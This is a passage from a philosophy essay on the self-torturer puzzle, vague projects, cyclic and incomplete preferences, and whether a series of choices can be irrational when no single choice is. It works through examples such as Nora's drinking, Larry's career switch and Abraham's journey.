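Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may reach a setting where he would give back all the money before he reaches one where he would refuse the next payment. As long as unbearable pain isn't too many steps away, larger payments could keep every advance attractive. But this can't happen if his preferences follow a single scale like the one in the table. Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that no amount of money would make up for the pain at the highest settings. On a single scale, the value of money must then have an upper limit that is too low to outweigh that pain. Larger payments can't raise the total value above this limit, so at least one advance on the way to the top must add more pain than its payment makes up for.

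Chappell's general reply is the sum-of-steps argument. In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* he also criticises the suggestion that the self-torturer cares about having a "relatively pain-free life", which no single advance could take away. Suppose the borderline between such a life and a painful one runs from 20 to 25 points of pain. Someone who cared only about this category could prefer an increase from 0 to 19 points to an increase from 19 to 25. Chappell finds this absurd because the first increase adds far more pain.

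This is convincing as a claim about pain. But the sum-of-steps argument doesn't prove that cyclic preferences are irrational, because it relies on a single scale, which defenders of such preferences reject. Defenders of the orthodox view also still need to explain why advancing always looks right.

### Choosing by similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore offer an explanation based on the work of Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein, who studied a shortcut people use to compare options with several features. If one option is better in every respect, people choose it. Otherwise, they ignore a feature on which the options are similar and decide by the rest. They use some further rule only if this doesn't settle the matter.

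An employer might use this shortcut to compare three job applicants on intelligence and experience. Xavier scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Yasmin scores 3 and 4, and Zoe scores 4 and 2. The employer ignores one-point differences, and if two applicants differ by more than that on both features, she chooses the more intelligent one. Xavier and Yasmin differ by only one point in intelligence, so she prefers Xavier for his experience. She prefers Yasmin to Zoe for the same reason. But Zoe scores two points higher than Xavier in intelligence, so the employer prefers Zoe to Xavier, and her preferences form a loop.

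The self-torturer makes the same mistake. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, he feels no discomfort 82 percent of the time at setting 10 and 81 percent of the time at setting 11. He treats these as the same and considers only the money. Because he does this at every setting, he never counts the pain that makes him prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. Nora's preferences would form the same loop if she ignored the effect of each further drink on her liver and considered only the pleasure of the evening.

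Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that the shortcut often works well, since it saves effort and most situations aren't designed to exploit it. When it fails, they suggest comparing each setting with a distant one. The man could ask how much money he would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, and might answer $60,000. He might also be willing to pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749. Each setting then gets a single number, and ranking the settings by these numbers can't produce a loop.

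Any method that assigns numbers will produce transitive preferences, so getting them here is no evidence that this method measures what he really wants. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore recommend repeating the exercise from a different starting point, such as setting 1,000, and examining any answers that conflict. Their best evidence that the loop is a mistake comes from Tversky's experiments. When he told people their choices formed a loop, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that such people might still feel drawn to the same choices if they saw the pairs again.

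### One more advance from the best setting

Budolfson describes a case that is harder for orthodox theory, in which a technician places the man at exactly the best setting and offers him one more advance. The man knows that the next setting is worse for him overall and that he will get no more offers. It still seems permissible for him to take $10,000 for an increase in pain that he can barely detect, if at all. Tenenbaum and Raffman also hold that he may accept an advance offered in isolation, although he must stop somewhere when he faces the whole series.

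He could justify this with a principle that permits him to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. But if he applies the principle at every setting, he ends up in agony, so it is acceptable only if another principle requires him to stop. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book Budolfson is discussing, proposes the further principle that rationality forbids him to end up with a terrible option when great ones are available.

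The isolated offer may look better than it is because we imagine what $10,000 would mean to us. In the table above, the man at setting 100 already has $1 million, and the next payment is worth only 0.99 units to him, slightly less than the pain. Accepting would be a mistake, but he would lose only 0.01 units out of 419. As with the few cigarettes, accepting may seem permissible only because the mistake is so small.

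Everyone in the dispute keeps the preference for setting 0 over setting 1,000. Arntzenius and McCarthy, Chappell, Voorhoeve and Binmore, and Budolfson's orthodox theorist all reject the claim that it is always rational to prefer the next setting. Quinn and Andreou keep that claim and reject the requirement that rational preferences be transitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow that it may have exceptions, but trace the puzzle to the same tension between single choices and their total as in the smoking example.

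The orthodox reply is stronger as an account of what is good for the man than as advice about when to stop. Budolfson points out that even after trying every setting, the man can't know what it is like to live with the pain and the money, so he can't identify the best setting in advance. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell that he has passed it, then stop. In the table, going 50 settings too far leaves him only about 10 units worse off, so the advice works well there. It would work badly for Nora, because liver damage may not become noticeable until long after the drinks that caused it.

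### Pollution without a conflict

In 2006, Andreou extended Quinn's puzzle to the environment, arguing that environmental damage can happen even without a conflict of interest. People usually explain such damage as a conflict between many parties, each of whom gains from polluting while the others bear most of the harm. That kind of conflict was the problem with the railway at Ithaca. But suppose a community makes every decision together and owns both a factory and the lake the factory pollutes. Each extra barrel of waste brings a clear benefit and makes no noticeable difference to the water. If the community approves each barrel for that reason, it can ruin a lake that all its members wanted to keep clean.

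The philosopher Luke Elson applies the puzzle to climate targets in a 2026 article published by the University of Reading. He says he would accept an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000, earned at £10,000 per turn of the dial, but that stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. Similarly, no scientific finding makes 2°C of warming exactly the right limit, and a slightly higher or lower figure might have served as well. Elson thinks we should still keep to the agreed target, because the argument for exceeding it slightly would apply again at every higher level.

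He adds that governments face this temptation too. A small increase in British aviation taxes could put people out of work and would make almost no difference to the climate. Much of the difficulty here comes from having many separate decision-makers, since Britain controls only a small share of the world's emissions and can't set the total the way the self-torturer sets his dial. Andreou's community does control its total, so its case is a better test of whether small steps alone can cause the problem. A small effect on the climate also isn't necessarily a negligible harm, because it may affect billions of people, just as a 0.3 percent shift in pain can add up to 44 days.

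The dispute about the self-torturer also affects how such a community should limit its pollution. If the orthodox reply is right, the community can charge for each barrel according to the harm it adds, and production will stop at about the right level without a target. If Andreou is right, the community may rationally prefer one more barrel at every level, however carefully it measures the harm, so it would have to decide how much waste the lake should hold in total.

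## Can a run of choices be irrational when no choice in it is?

Suppose Nora ruins her health over twenty-five years of pleasant evenings. The sum-of-steps argument implies that she must have gone wrong on at least one of those evenings, provided that a single scale measures how well her life is going. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she need not have gone wrong on any of them. They think a person can be irrational over a long period without being irrational at any moment in it, and they call this "top-down irrationality".

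### Projects that depend on no single action

Their theory is about vague projects. A vague project is an aim that needs many actions but has no sharp point of success or failure and no single action it depends on. Their main example is writing a book, for which they list five conditions. Nora's aim of staying healthy into old age meets similar ones:

1. It takes many separate actions, such as walking to choir practice, going to bed on time and refusing a drink.
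2. None of these actions is necessary. If she had accepted any one of the drinks she refused, she would still have stayed healthy.
3. On many occasions she would rather do something else, because this one action is so unlikely to make a difference.
4. If she did what she would rather do on all of those occasions, she would lose her health.
5. She would rather refuse every drink than lose her health.

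Tenenbaum and Raffman admit that the fifth condition is stronger than they need. Someone who worked on a book at every possible moment might have a miserable life, so the condition only has to hold for a large set of occasions.

An aim can be vague without being a vague project. Suppose someone wants to give a hair-growth product to everyone who is bald. It is unclear exactly who counts as bald, but she could achieve her aim by pressing one button.

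An aim can also leave someone a choice of means even if it isn't a vague project. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home passes seven shops and doesn't need to stop at any particular one. But if she has passed six, she must stop at the seventh. Nora would be in this position if the safe limit were exactly 100 evenings of drinking a year. If there is no exact limit, no evening is like the seventh shop, and her permission to drink never clearly ends.

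### One requirement and many permissions

Tenenbaum and Raffman judge a vague project from two perspectives. The extended perspective covers the whole period in which someone pursues the project, and its one requirement is that her actions together achieve the aim in an acceptable way. The punctate perspective covers a single moment and the options open then. From this perspective, the project makes it permissible for her to act for its sake, even if she would prefer to do something else and this particular action isn't necessary.

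So Nora may refuse tonight's wine for the sake of her health, although she would enjoy it and it would probably do no harm. She may also drink it, but she must refuse often enough over the years.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that this only applies the familiar principle of rationality that anyone with an aim must take the necessary means to it. The principle doesn't require Nora to refuse tonight's wine, because refusing tonight isn't necessary to her aim. But she must sometimes be permitted to refuse, or she couldn't satisfy the principle.

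The permissions have limits. A writer may not stay at her desk to type a few more pages while someone she loves is in a burning building. The project also does not permit her to spend her last hours typing if she is dying and has no hope of finishing the book.

The self-torturer has two vague projects: to live a relatively pain-free life and to make enough money. If he had only the first, he could rationally refuse every payment. But to make enough money as well, he must earn a reasonable sum and stop before the pain ruins his life. Any stopping point that achieves both aims is rational.

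He doesn't need a formula to find one. People who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually return to it with enough time left, without calculating the last second at which they could.

This theory offers less guidance than orthodox choice theory. If a man wants to make as much money as possible and to live entirely without pain, he must revise at least one of these aims once he learns about the device. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think reasoning about means can tell him which to revise. They accept that there may be no procedure for working out what a person with vague projects should do in every situation.

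### The same offer, alone and in a series

The theory rests mainly on a principle that Tenenbaum and Raffman call Non-Segmentation. Under this principle, the self-torturer must stop before the end when he faces the whole series of offers, but he may accept a single step, and perhaps must, if someone offers him only that step.

They illustrate this with Barry, who has chronic back pain. We can suppose that it hurts as much as the device would at the setting where its user ought to stop. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection of a drug that may help the body absorb vitamin A. The injection will make his back worse, but too slightly for him to feel the difference. A long series of injections would leave him in agony, but the researchers want to give him only one. It seems obvious that he may take the money. Under orthodox theory, however, the injection and the corresponding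 turn of the dial must get the same verdict if they lead to the same pain and wealth.

The condition about wealth matters because, if Barry is less rich than the self-torturer has become, orthodox theory can allow him to accept the injection and still require the self-torturer to stop. Tenenbaum's blog post *Rational Powers in Action III* avoids this reply by assuming that the two are equally wealthy. But it also describes Barry looking forward to a new kitchen, which someone who had collected $100,000 at each of many settings could already afford. If Barry is a multimillionaire in constant pain, it is less obvious that he should accept more pain for more money.

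A second case involves a self-torturer with amnesia. At each stage he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He accepts every time and ends up in agony. He seems unlucky, whereas an ordinary self-torturer who made the same choices would seem irrational. Why should it matter that the ordinary self-torturer knows about his other choices, if those choices don't change what the next step will bring?

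Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a vague project bears on a choice only if the person knows that the choice is one of many and that the project depends on how he makes them. The amnesiac doesn't know this. An orthodox theorist could reply instead that both men may make the same small mistakes at the higher settings, but the ordinary self-torturer has no excuse because he, unlike the amnesiac, can see them adding up.

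### Rationality over time and at each moment

Tenenbaum developed these ideas into a general theory in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*, which he summarises in *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum 2023). He starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake, whereas orthodox theory starts from what a person prefers at a given moment. His central claim is that a person's rationality over a period does not "supervene" on her rationality at each moment in it, so two people could be equally rational at every moment of a year even though only one was rational over the year as a whole.

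He derives this from the example of a man who takes a break from baking a cake to listen to the radio. The man hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready.

- There is no exact last moment at which he can go back to the kitchen and still bake an acceptable cake, or at least none that he could know. His aim therefore never requires him to go back at this very moment.
- At each moment he would rather listen for another millisecond, which makes no difference to the cake.
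- If rationality required him to follow this preference every time, he could never rationally finish a cake. It must therefore permit him to go back even though he would rather listen.
- Because he is still trying to bake a cake, he must use this permission at some point.
- But he could fail to use it at every moment until it was clearly too late. He would then have broken no requirement at any moment, and yet he would have been irrational over the afternoon.

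Tenenbaum finds the same pattern in people who waste a day on Twitter, since reading one more tweet never damages anyone's career. He also concludes that it can be ideally rational to settle for "enough", which people often defend as a shortcut for those who can't work out the best option. He thinks no best combination of radio and baking exists. A person needs practical judgment, the ability to do enough for an aim over time even though no particular moment requires it.

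If Nora gave up her aim whenever it became inconvenient, she might still be open to criticism. Tenenbaum considers two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a deadly rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the aim but never gets past the rabbit, so he fails to take the means to his aim. Shifter avoids this failure by abandoning the aim at once, but Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality, because her cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever aims she might have. Nora is more like Sticker, since she values her health the whole time.

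### Is it only the paradox of the heap?

The cake argument relies on the claim that one more moment never makes the difference. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), compares this to the claim behind the paradox of the heap, that one grain of sand never makes the difference. Most philosophers think the claim about sand is false. Some hold that it is indeterminate which grain makes the difference, and others that there is a definite answer we don't know.

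Elson takes an example from the philosopher Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills. One stone more or less never seems to matter, so he never seems to have a reason to start. Elson first supposes that a cairn consists of exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and night falls in ten hours. The cairn is worth 200 units to the shepherd, and he loses 4 units for each stone he moves because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. As orthodox theory implies, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start building, for a net gain of 200 − 60, or 140 units. Elson argues that even if "cairn" is vague, there is still a point at which the shepherd should stop waiting, although that point is indeterminate or unknown.

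Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison and replied that the self-torturer must do more than find the last bearable level of pain. At each setting he must also decide whether a little more pain is worth the money. Elson answers that the boundary between settings where it is worth it and settings where it isn't is also vague. At low settings the money is clearly worth the extra pain, at high settings it clearly isn't, and in between it is unclear. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in the unclear zone, because those are the only settings that aren't definitely ruled out as the best.

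Elson's advice is close to Tenenbaum and Raffman's, but it doesn't require permission to choose less than the best. He concedes that his solution is incomplete, because it sets aside the version in which the man can't feel the increases at all.

If a last safe moment exists but the baker doesn't know when it is, orthodox theory can treat it like the unknown threshold of Nora's liver. He should return to the kitchen once the expected loss from waiting another minute exceeds his enjoyment of the radio. Tenenbaum says his argument also works if the last moment exists but is unknowable, but that claim seems too strong.

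Tenenbaum has a better reply to Elson: repeated gambles produce the same puzzle without any vague boundary. For example, the smoker stops because she doesn't want her total risk to become too high. Orthodox theory can't accommodate her reason, but Tenenbaum's theory can. He treats a person's attitude to risk as part of how she specifies her aims, and expects his theory to allow a wider range of attitudes than the philosopher Lara Buchak's liberal alternative to expected utility theory. Elson's objection therefore weakens the argument about cakes more than the argument about risks.

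### Does anyone just want to be healthy enough?

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that our aims are vague. A writer normally wants a better book and also wants to spend less time on it, and every improvement in either respect counts for something. Someone who wishes for a restful night wants more rest rather than less. Although "restful" is vague, the desire is a matter of degree, so a minute of lost sleep can matter even if the night still counts as restful. Chappell allows a possible exception for whimsical desires. For example, a child on a first flight may want to be inside a cloud, and it may be unclear whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

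This objection is convincing for health. Nora has little reason to care whether a doctor would still describe her as healthy. She cares about how long she will live and what she will be able to do, and a little more liver damage makes both slightly worse. Tenenbaum concedes part of the point. He regards health as a general means, something that helps people pursue whatever other aims they have, and he thinks it can be clearly ranked from worse to better in some broad respects, such as life expectancy. He also says orthodox theory is especially compelling for aims of this kind.

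But even if each aim is graded, Nora may have no exact rate at which she would trade one for another. Tenenbaum asks whether someone who reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job has a better life than someone who reads 3,181 and does it slightly better. Nora's health and her evenings with friends may be just as hard to compare. Chappell accepts that two goods can be roughly incomparable, but he points out that this doesn't make either one vague. If he is right, some of what Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute to vague aims may come from graded aims that can't be precisely compared.

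### What is she doing when she pours the glass?

In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou (2023) accepts that some aims are vague and agrees that rationality over a period isn't just rationality at each moment. But she doubts that a run of choices could be irrational if every moment in it were free of fault. Her argument depends on the difference between what a person completes in a moment and what they are in the course of doing. Someone who turns on the oven to bake a cake is already baking a cake, even if the kitchen then burns down and the cake never gets made.

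In the same way, a woman who keeps putting off her book may be frittering away her life at a moment when all she completes is a click on a web page. This can be true even if a near-death experience changes her the next day and she goes on to achieve great things. If frittering away her life conflicts with her aims, she is irrational at that moment, although the click itself is harmless.

On this view, Nora may be ruining her health as she pours tonight's wine, and if she is, we can criticise her tonight. The criticism still depends on the longer activity, because tonight's conduct is irrational in virtue of the fact that she is ruining her health. Andreou therefore keeps Tenenbaum's claim that the moments don't determine the whole, and rejects only his stronger suggestion that a person could be rational at every moment and irrational overall.

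It is difficult to tell which activity an evening's drinking belongs to. Of two women who pour the same glass of wine, only the one who is not disposed to cut down before long is ruining her health. Andreou says that what a person is doing depends partly on her dispositions and capacities, and Nora may not know her own well enough to tell whether she is ruining her health.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also asks what action the person is performing, but begins with a gap in Tenenbaum and Raffman's theory. Suppose a nuclear power plant near your office is leaking radiation. Staying to work on an article will probably shorten your life considerably, and you could leave and finish it at home. Staying would be absurd, even though it would serve a vague project. This suggests a rule that if one option substantially helps an important project and the alternative makes no appreciable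 difference to any project, you should take the option that helps. But by the same rule, it seems the self-torturer should accept every payment, since the money helps him and a single refusal barely affects his pain. White argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman haven't explained why the permission to act for a vague project applies to him and not to you.

White's own solution treats the self-torturer's move from setting 399 to setting 400 as also completing a move from 0 to 400. He knew from the start that the offers would continue, so he must be able to defend the whole move, even if he never planned it. He may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the outset. If 300 is the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one, he may advance to 300 but no further, because he does not prefer any higher setting to all those below it. If he finds neighbouring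 settings too hard to compare, he can consider only every fiftieth setting.

This may look like the mistake of letting past costs influence a decision about the future. White replies with the example of a promise to bring home some milk. If the nearest shop closed early, it is acceptable to go home without any. But if it closed while you were having a beer with friends, you should walk to the shop further away. The walk is equally long in both cases, but in the second you are responsible for having to make it.

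White's rule satisfies Non-Segmentation, because whether a plan is reasonable depends on the alternatives. Setting 800 is a sensible choice if the only other option is 799, but not if the man could have stopped at 300. Within the series, though, one step is at fault under the rule, the one from 300 to 301. The rule also applies only if a person could have made a suitable plan at the start. The self-torturer knew exactly what offers he would get, but Nora at thirty could not have foreseen most of her evenings and could have planned for them only in general terms.

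### Great, satisfactory and terrible outcomes

Tenenbaum and Raffman require an acceptable outcome, but it is hard to say what makes an outcome acceptable when preferences run in a loop. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, finds it misleading to describe the puzzle as how rational choices can lead the man to an outcome he likes less than his starting point. Because his preferences form a loop, for every setting there is another he prefers, so his preference for 0 over 1,000 can't be enough to explain what is wrong with ending at 1,000.

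She distinguishes relational appraisals, which compare one option with another as preferences do, from categorial appraisals, which place an option in a category such as "great" or "terrible". The self-torturer's categories need not form a loop, since he may consider the lowest settings satisfactory, the middle ones great and the highest terrible.

Andreou uses these categories to define an acceptable outcome. If there are options to which the self-torturer prefers no other, only those are acceptable. If there are none, as in his case, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. This is often stricter than requiring a "good enough" outcome. If setting 0 is satisfactory and setting 20 is great, he shouldn't stop at 0. But if every available option is bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

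By this test, Nora has chosen badly if she ends up with a tolerable old age when she could have had a great one, but she can't use the test to decide which evenings to give up.

In *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, Tenenbaum (2024) examines whether categories can play this role for someone with the self-torturer's preferences. Budolfson notes that orthodox theory can explain such categories without accepting a loop. In the earlier numerical example, the combined value of money and pain rises to 419 units at setting 100 and then falls. If "great" means more than 400 units, the great settings run from 51 to 173. The categories then simply divide up a single scale, on which one setting is best.

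He also doubts that the self-torturer could always apply Andreou's test. The test permits the self-torturer to stop at 51, near the lower end of the great range. But the self-torturer only learns how good each setting is by living with it, and at 51 he may not yet have enough evidence to know he has reached that range.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, argues that Andreou doesn't need categories once she judges a series of choices as a whole, because preferences alone can rule out the bad outcomes, even if those preferences form a loop. Thoma uses a rule from tournament theory that excludes any option that another option "covers". Option A covers option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything that she prefers B to.

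For example, the coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. The trader's scheme leaves her with her original cup, which has one lump, and a few cents less. She would rather have that cup without paying, and she also prefers it to two lumps, the only option that the paid-for cup beats. One lump without the payment therefore covers one lump with it, so she mustn't end up paying. None of the three cups without a payment covers another, so she may choose any of them. Similarly, a setting with little pain and a good sum of money covers one that involves agony.

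Thoma then questions whether preferences or categories are the ultimate standard. People usually start with attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain or more money, and then form an overall judgment of an option, which can be mistaken. Someone might call one option great and another merely good, although the second is better in one respect and worse in none. It would be irrational to choose the "great" option just because of its label. If Nora calls her life great because she has forgotten to consider her liver, Andreou's test gives her the wrong answer for the same reason.

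### Judging only the present moment

The view most opposed to Tenenbaum's is time-slice rationality, which holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a person at a single time. Thoma cites Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) as an extended defence of it. On this view, what Nora did last year affects whether tonight's choice is rational only through what she believes, wants or intends tonight. Paul Weirich, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman quote, applies a similar idea to long actions. He holds that swimming the English Channel is rational only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

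If rationality concerns only single moments, then either Nora was irrational on particular evenings during those twenty-five years, or her ruined health is a misfortune that doesn't show any irrationality. The amnesiac is no problem for this view, because his beliefs differ from the ordinary self-torturer's at every stage. It is harder to explain what the ordinary self-torturer's extra knowledge should lead him to do, given that he can always take one more step and stop at the next.

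A defender could point to Nora's intentions. On a given evening she wants to stay healthy and knows that she will have to cut down at some point. If she doesn't intend to, her attitudes conflict, and she is irrational that evening even if the drink itself is permissible. But every evening she might sincerely intend to cut down soon. Early on, her attitudes would fit together, and a time-slice theorist would have nothing to criticise. After twenty years she would have strong evidence that she won't carry out this intention, and it would be irrational to keep believing that she will, but much of the damage might already be done by then.

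## Can values that resist comparison lead to the same loss?

If Nora has no exact rate at which she would trade health for money or for time with her friends, her preferences are incomplete. Such preferences can lead her to give up some of her health and get nothing in return, even if they never change and never form a loop.

### The small-improvement test

Incomplete preferences are easy to mistake for indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with the example of Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She prefers neither. If she thought they were equally good, she would prefer any improved version of the holiday to the course. But she doesn't prefer a seven-day holiday to the course, even though she prefers it to the six-day one. So the six-day holiday and the course can't be equally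 good for her. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) contrasts two choices. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if a dollar is added to the egg.

The test rules out equality, but Kay may still prefer the course without realising it. An extra day at the beach wouldn't help her find out, though getting to know herself better could. If her preferences are really incomplete, she could know everything about both options and about herself and still have no preference. Not knowing how much she would enjoy the course is a different problem, which orthodox theory can handle. She would compare the expected utilities of the two options, and an extra day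 would break any tie.

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness is vagueness* that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness. For example, neither of two colours may seem redder, yet they may not seem equally red. Rabinowicz doubts in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that vagueness rules out other kinds of incommensurability. Whoever is right, Nora's problem can arise whenever she treats two options as impossible to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often do this just because measuring very different things on one scale takes too much effort.

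Orthodox decision theory regards incomplete preferences as irrational. Bales, Cohen and Handfield object in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and that the theory gives no guidance to people who have them.

### How two permissible moves can cause a loss

Suppose Nora has a day job that pays modestly and leaves her in good health (A). She could take a night job that pays more but would damage her health (B). If she later returned to the day job, she would earn what she earned before, but her health would not fully recover (A−). She prefers A to A−, but she can't rank A against B, or B against A−.

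A natural rule for someone with incomplete preferences is that she may choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. Under this rule, Nora may leave A for B. Later, when A is no longer available, she may leave B for A−. If she makes both switches, she ends up with the same pay as at the start but worse health.

Suppose Nora scores her health out of 100 and thinks each point is worth between €1,000 and €5,000 a year, with no exact figure. She prefers one option to another only if it is better at every rate in this range. In A she has 80 points of health and earns €40,000. In B she has 70 points and earns €60,000. In A− she has 78 points and earns €40,000.

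| Move | Health | Pay | Net value at €1,000 a point | Net value at €5,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −10 | +€20,000 | +€10,000 | −€30,000 |
| B to A− | +8 | −€20,000 | −€12,000 | +€20,000 |
| Both moves | −2 | 0 | −€2,000 | −€10,000 |

The sum-of-steps argument still holds at each rate, so at least one of the two moves must be a loss. If a point of health is worth less than €2,000, only the return to the day job is a mistake, and if it is worth more than €2,500, only the move to the night job is. Since Nora has no exact rate, she can't say which move was wrong.

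Each time Nora repeats the two moves, she loses another 2 points. After 20 rounds she has 40 points of health, and after 35 rounds she has 10, still earning €40,000 a year. She could also lose almost 16 points in a single round, because she may give up almost 20 points for a raise of €20,000 and later give up the same €20,000 to regain little more than 4. If she had a single exact rate, she would never accept fewer points back than she had given up for the same money.

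Her preferences may stop the decline at some level. Suppose that once she is down to 40 points, each further point is worth at least €3,000 to her. The night job would take another 10 points, worth at least €30,000 to her, so she must refuse it. But this protects her only after she has lost half her health, because the comparison was not clear before then.

Such a loss depends on going back and forth. If Nora only ever gave up health for pay, at €2,000 a point, each move would be a gain at the lowest rate in her range, and so would the whole series. Her evenings of drinking also go in only one direction, so a fixed range of rates can't explain how they could leave her definitely worse off. It better explains how someone can lose by giving up health for income in some years and income for health in others.

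From the outside, wavering can look like cyclic preferences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) mentions that consumers whose preferences are transitive but incomplete may choose in a loop when they must choose. An observer might see Nora choose B over A, A− over B, and A over A−, and conclude that she is like the self-torturer. But the self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before, whereas Nora has no preference between the two jobs.

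### Abraham and Larry

Broome's best-known example, from *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), is the biblical story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving a son's life are such different values that they are incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Abraham may therefore set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may turn back, because the two options are still incommensurable. Although each choice seems defensible, together they lead to a worse result than staying at home, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son.

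Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention* describes a case with lower stakes. Larry can't rank becoming a professional footballer against becoming a stay-at-home dad, and a difference of $200 wouldn't settle the matter. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. The next day he changes his mind and tells the manager of Barcelona that he is leaving the team. He becomes a stay-at-home dad, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD, and the $200 he spent on football is wasted.

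Most people would say that Larry was foolish, but Tenenbaum thinks he has broken no requirement of rationality. In a variation, Larry mishears a phone call and believes that the team has dropped him, so he gives up football. His cousin then calls back to correct him, and Larry decides to be a stay-at-home dad anyway. He wastes the same $200 and seems just as foolish or sensible as in the original case. Yet this time he had a good reason to abandon his first plan, so a requirement to stick to one's plans can't explain why the original Larry seems irrational.

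Tenenbaum suggests that we think Larry is irrational because we imagine him continuing to change his mind. If he did so every month for ten years, at $200 a time, he would waste $24,000. That would be irrational, but it doesn't follow that he may never change his mind. Similarly, accepting every drink at a party would be disastrous, but that is no reason to refuse them all.

Tenenbaum condemns repeated changes of mind only if they leave Larry without enough money for his aims. Andreou disagrees. She argues that something still seems to have gone wrong if these changes take him from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one. She also points out that Larry differs from the self-torturer, who prefers some other setting wherever he stops. Larry could have had an outcome with no alternative he liked better, such as being a stay-at-home dad who still had the $200. In her view, a rational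 person can and should aim for such an outcome, so wasting even a small sum is a mistake.

She is right that Larry did worse than he could have, by his own standards. But this doesn't settle what he should do once he has bought the ball and net. To avoid waste, he would have to become a footballer because of a $200 purchase, although he believes that $200 shouldn't decide between the two lives. On the other hand, he doesn't prefer being a dad to being a footballer, so sticking with football wouldn't mean giving up a life he prefers.

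### Not taking less than you turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that would prevent these losses by forbidding you to choose any option you consider worse than one you previously turned down. Under this rule, Nora may not go on to A− after leaving A for B, and Larry may not become a dad who has wasted $200 after turning down being a dad with no wasted money.

Thornley proves that the rule doesn't force a person to act against her preferences if those preferences are transitive, she knows what choices lie ahead, and she can predict what she would choose. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between C and D. The rule excludes C because it is worse than A, so she must take D. If she preferred C to D, then D would also be worse than A, because her preferences are transitive. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

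The rule can give bad advice if Nora turned down A without understanding what would follow. She may not have expected to be able to return to the day job, or may have discovered only later how much the night job harms her. Suppose the night job turns out to be so harmful that she now prefers A− to it. Refusing A− would keep her in a job she wants to leave without restoring the health she had in A.

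The rule has a disturbing result in Abraham's case even if he foresees everything. When he sets out, he turns down staying at home. Turning back is worse than staying at home would have been, so the rule forbids it, and he must kill Isaac. Abraham doesn't prefer turning back to the sacrifice, so the rule doesn't make him act against a preference. But it seems wrong that he may no longer save his son's life because he has already damaged his son's trust.

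Gustafsson would fault the first step instead. He argues that someone who ends up with A− should regret having given up A, because at the second choice she turned down only B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. He therefore recommends precaution. Abraham should stay at home, because setting out can't lead to anything he prefers and may lead to something worse. But then he also isn't permitted to set out to obey God, although obeying would have been permissible if a single decision had settled the matter.

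*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes another solution, the economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule. Under this rule, a person leaves her default option only for something she prefers. If Nora's preferences are transitive and her current job is always the default, each move makes her better off, so she can never end up worse off than she started. But she can never choose the night job. Someone with the same preferences who starts in the night job might never leave it, so the two could lead very different lives only because they started in different jobs.

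### Should the past matter?

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* examines a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Suppose you can't rank a safari holiday against a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 to either wouldn't change that. On Monday, one box contains tickets for the safari and another contains tickets for the scuba holiday, and you must put $50 in one of them. On Tuesday, you choose a box to keep. If you put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, you have given up $50 for nothing, because you could have put it in the scuba box.

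This seems irrational, but the reason isn't clear. On Tuesday, you are choosing between a safari with $50 and a scuba holiday without it. If someone had offered you only these two options, you could have taken either. As Bradley explains, the philosopher Adam Elga objects to making Tuesday's choice depend on Monday's, because your options and preferences are the same in both situations. Gustafsson makes a similar point about cases like Nora's. By the second choice, A is no longer available, and the chance to keep it is a sunk cost, a loss that no choice can now undo.

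Two people might have the same night job, health and preferences, and both could move to the same day job. One has always worked nights, while the other turned down the day job years ago, when she was healthier. Under Thornley's rule, only the first may take the day job. White's milk example suggests that the past can make such a difference, since someone who promised to bring milk but stayed for a beer may have to walk to a shop further away. But that obligation comes from a promise to someone else, and Nora has not promised anyone that she will work nights.

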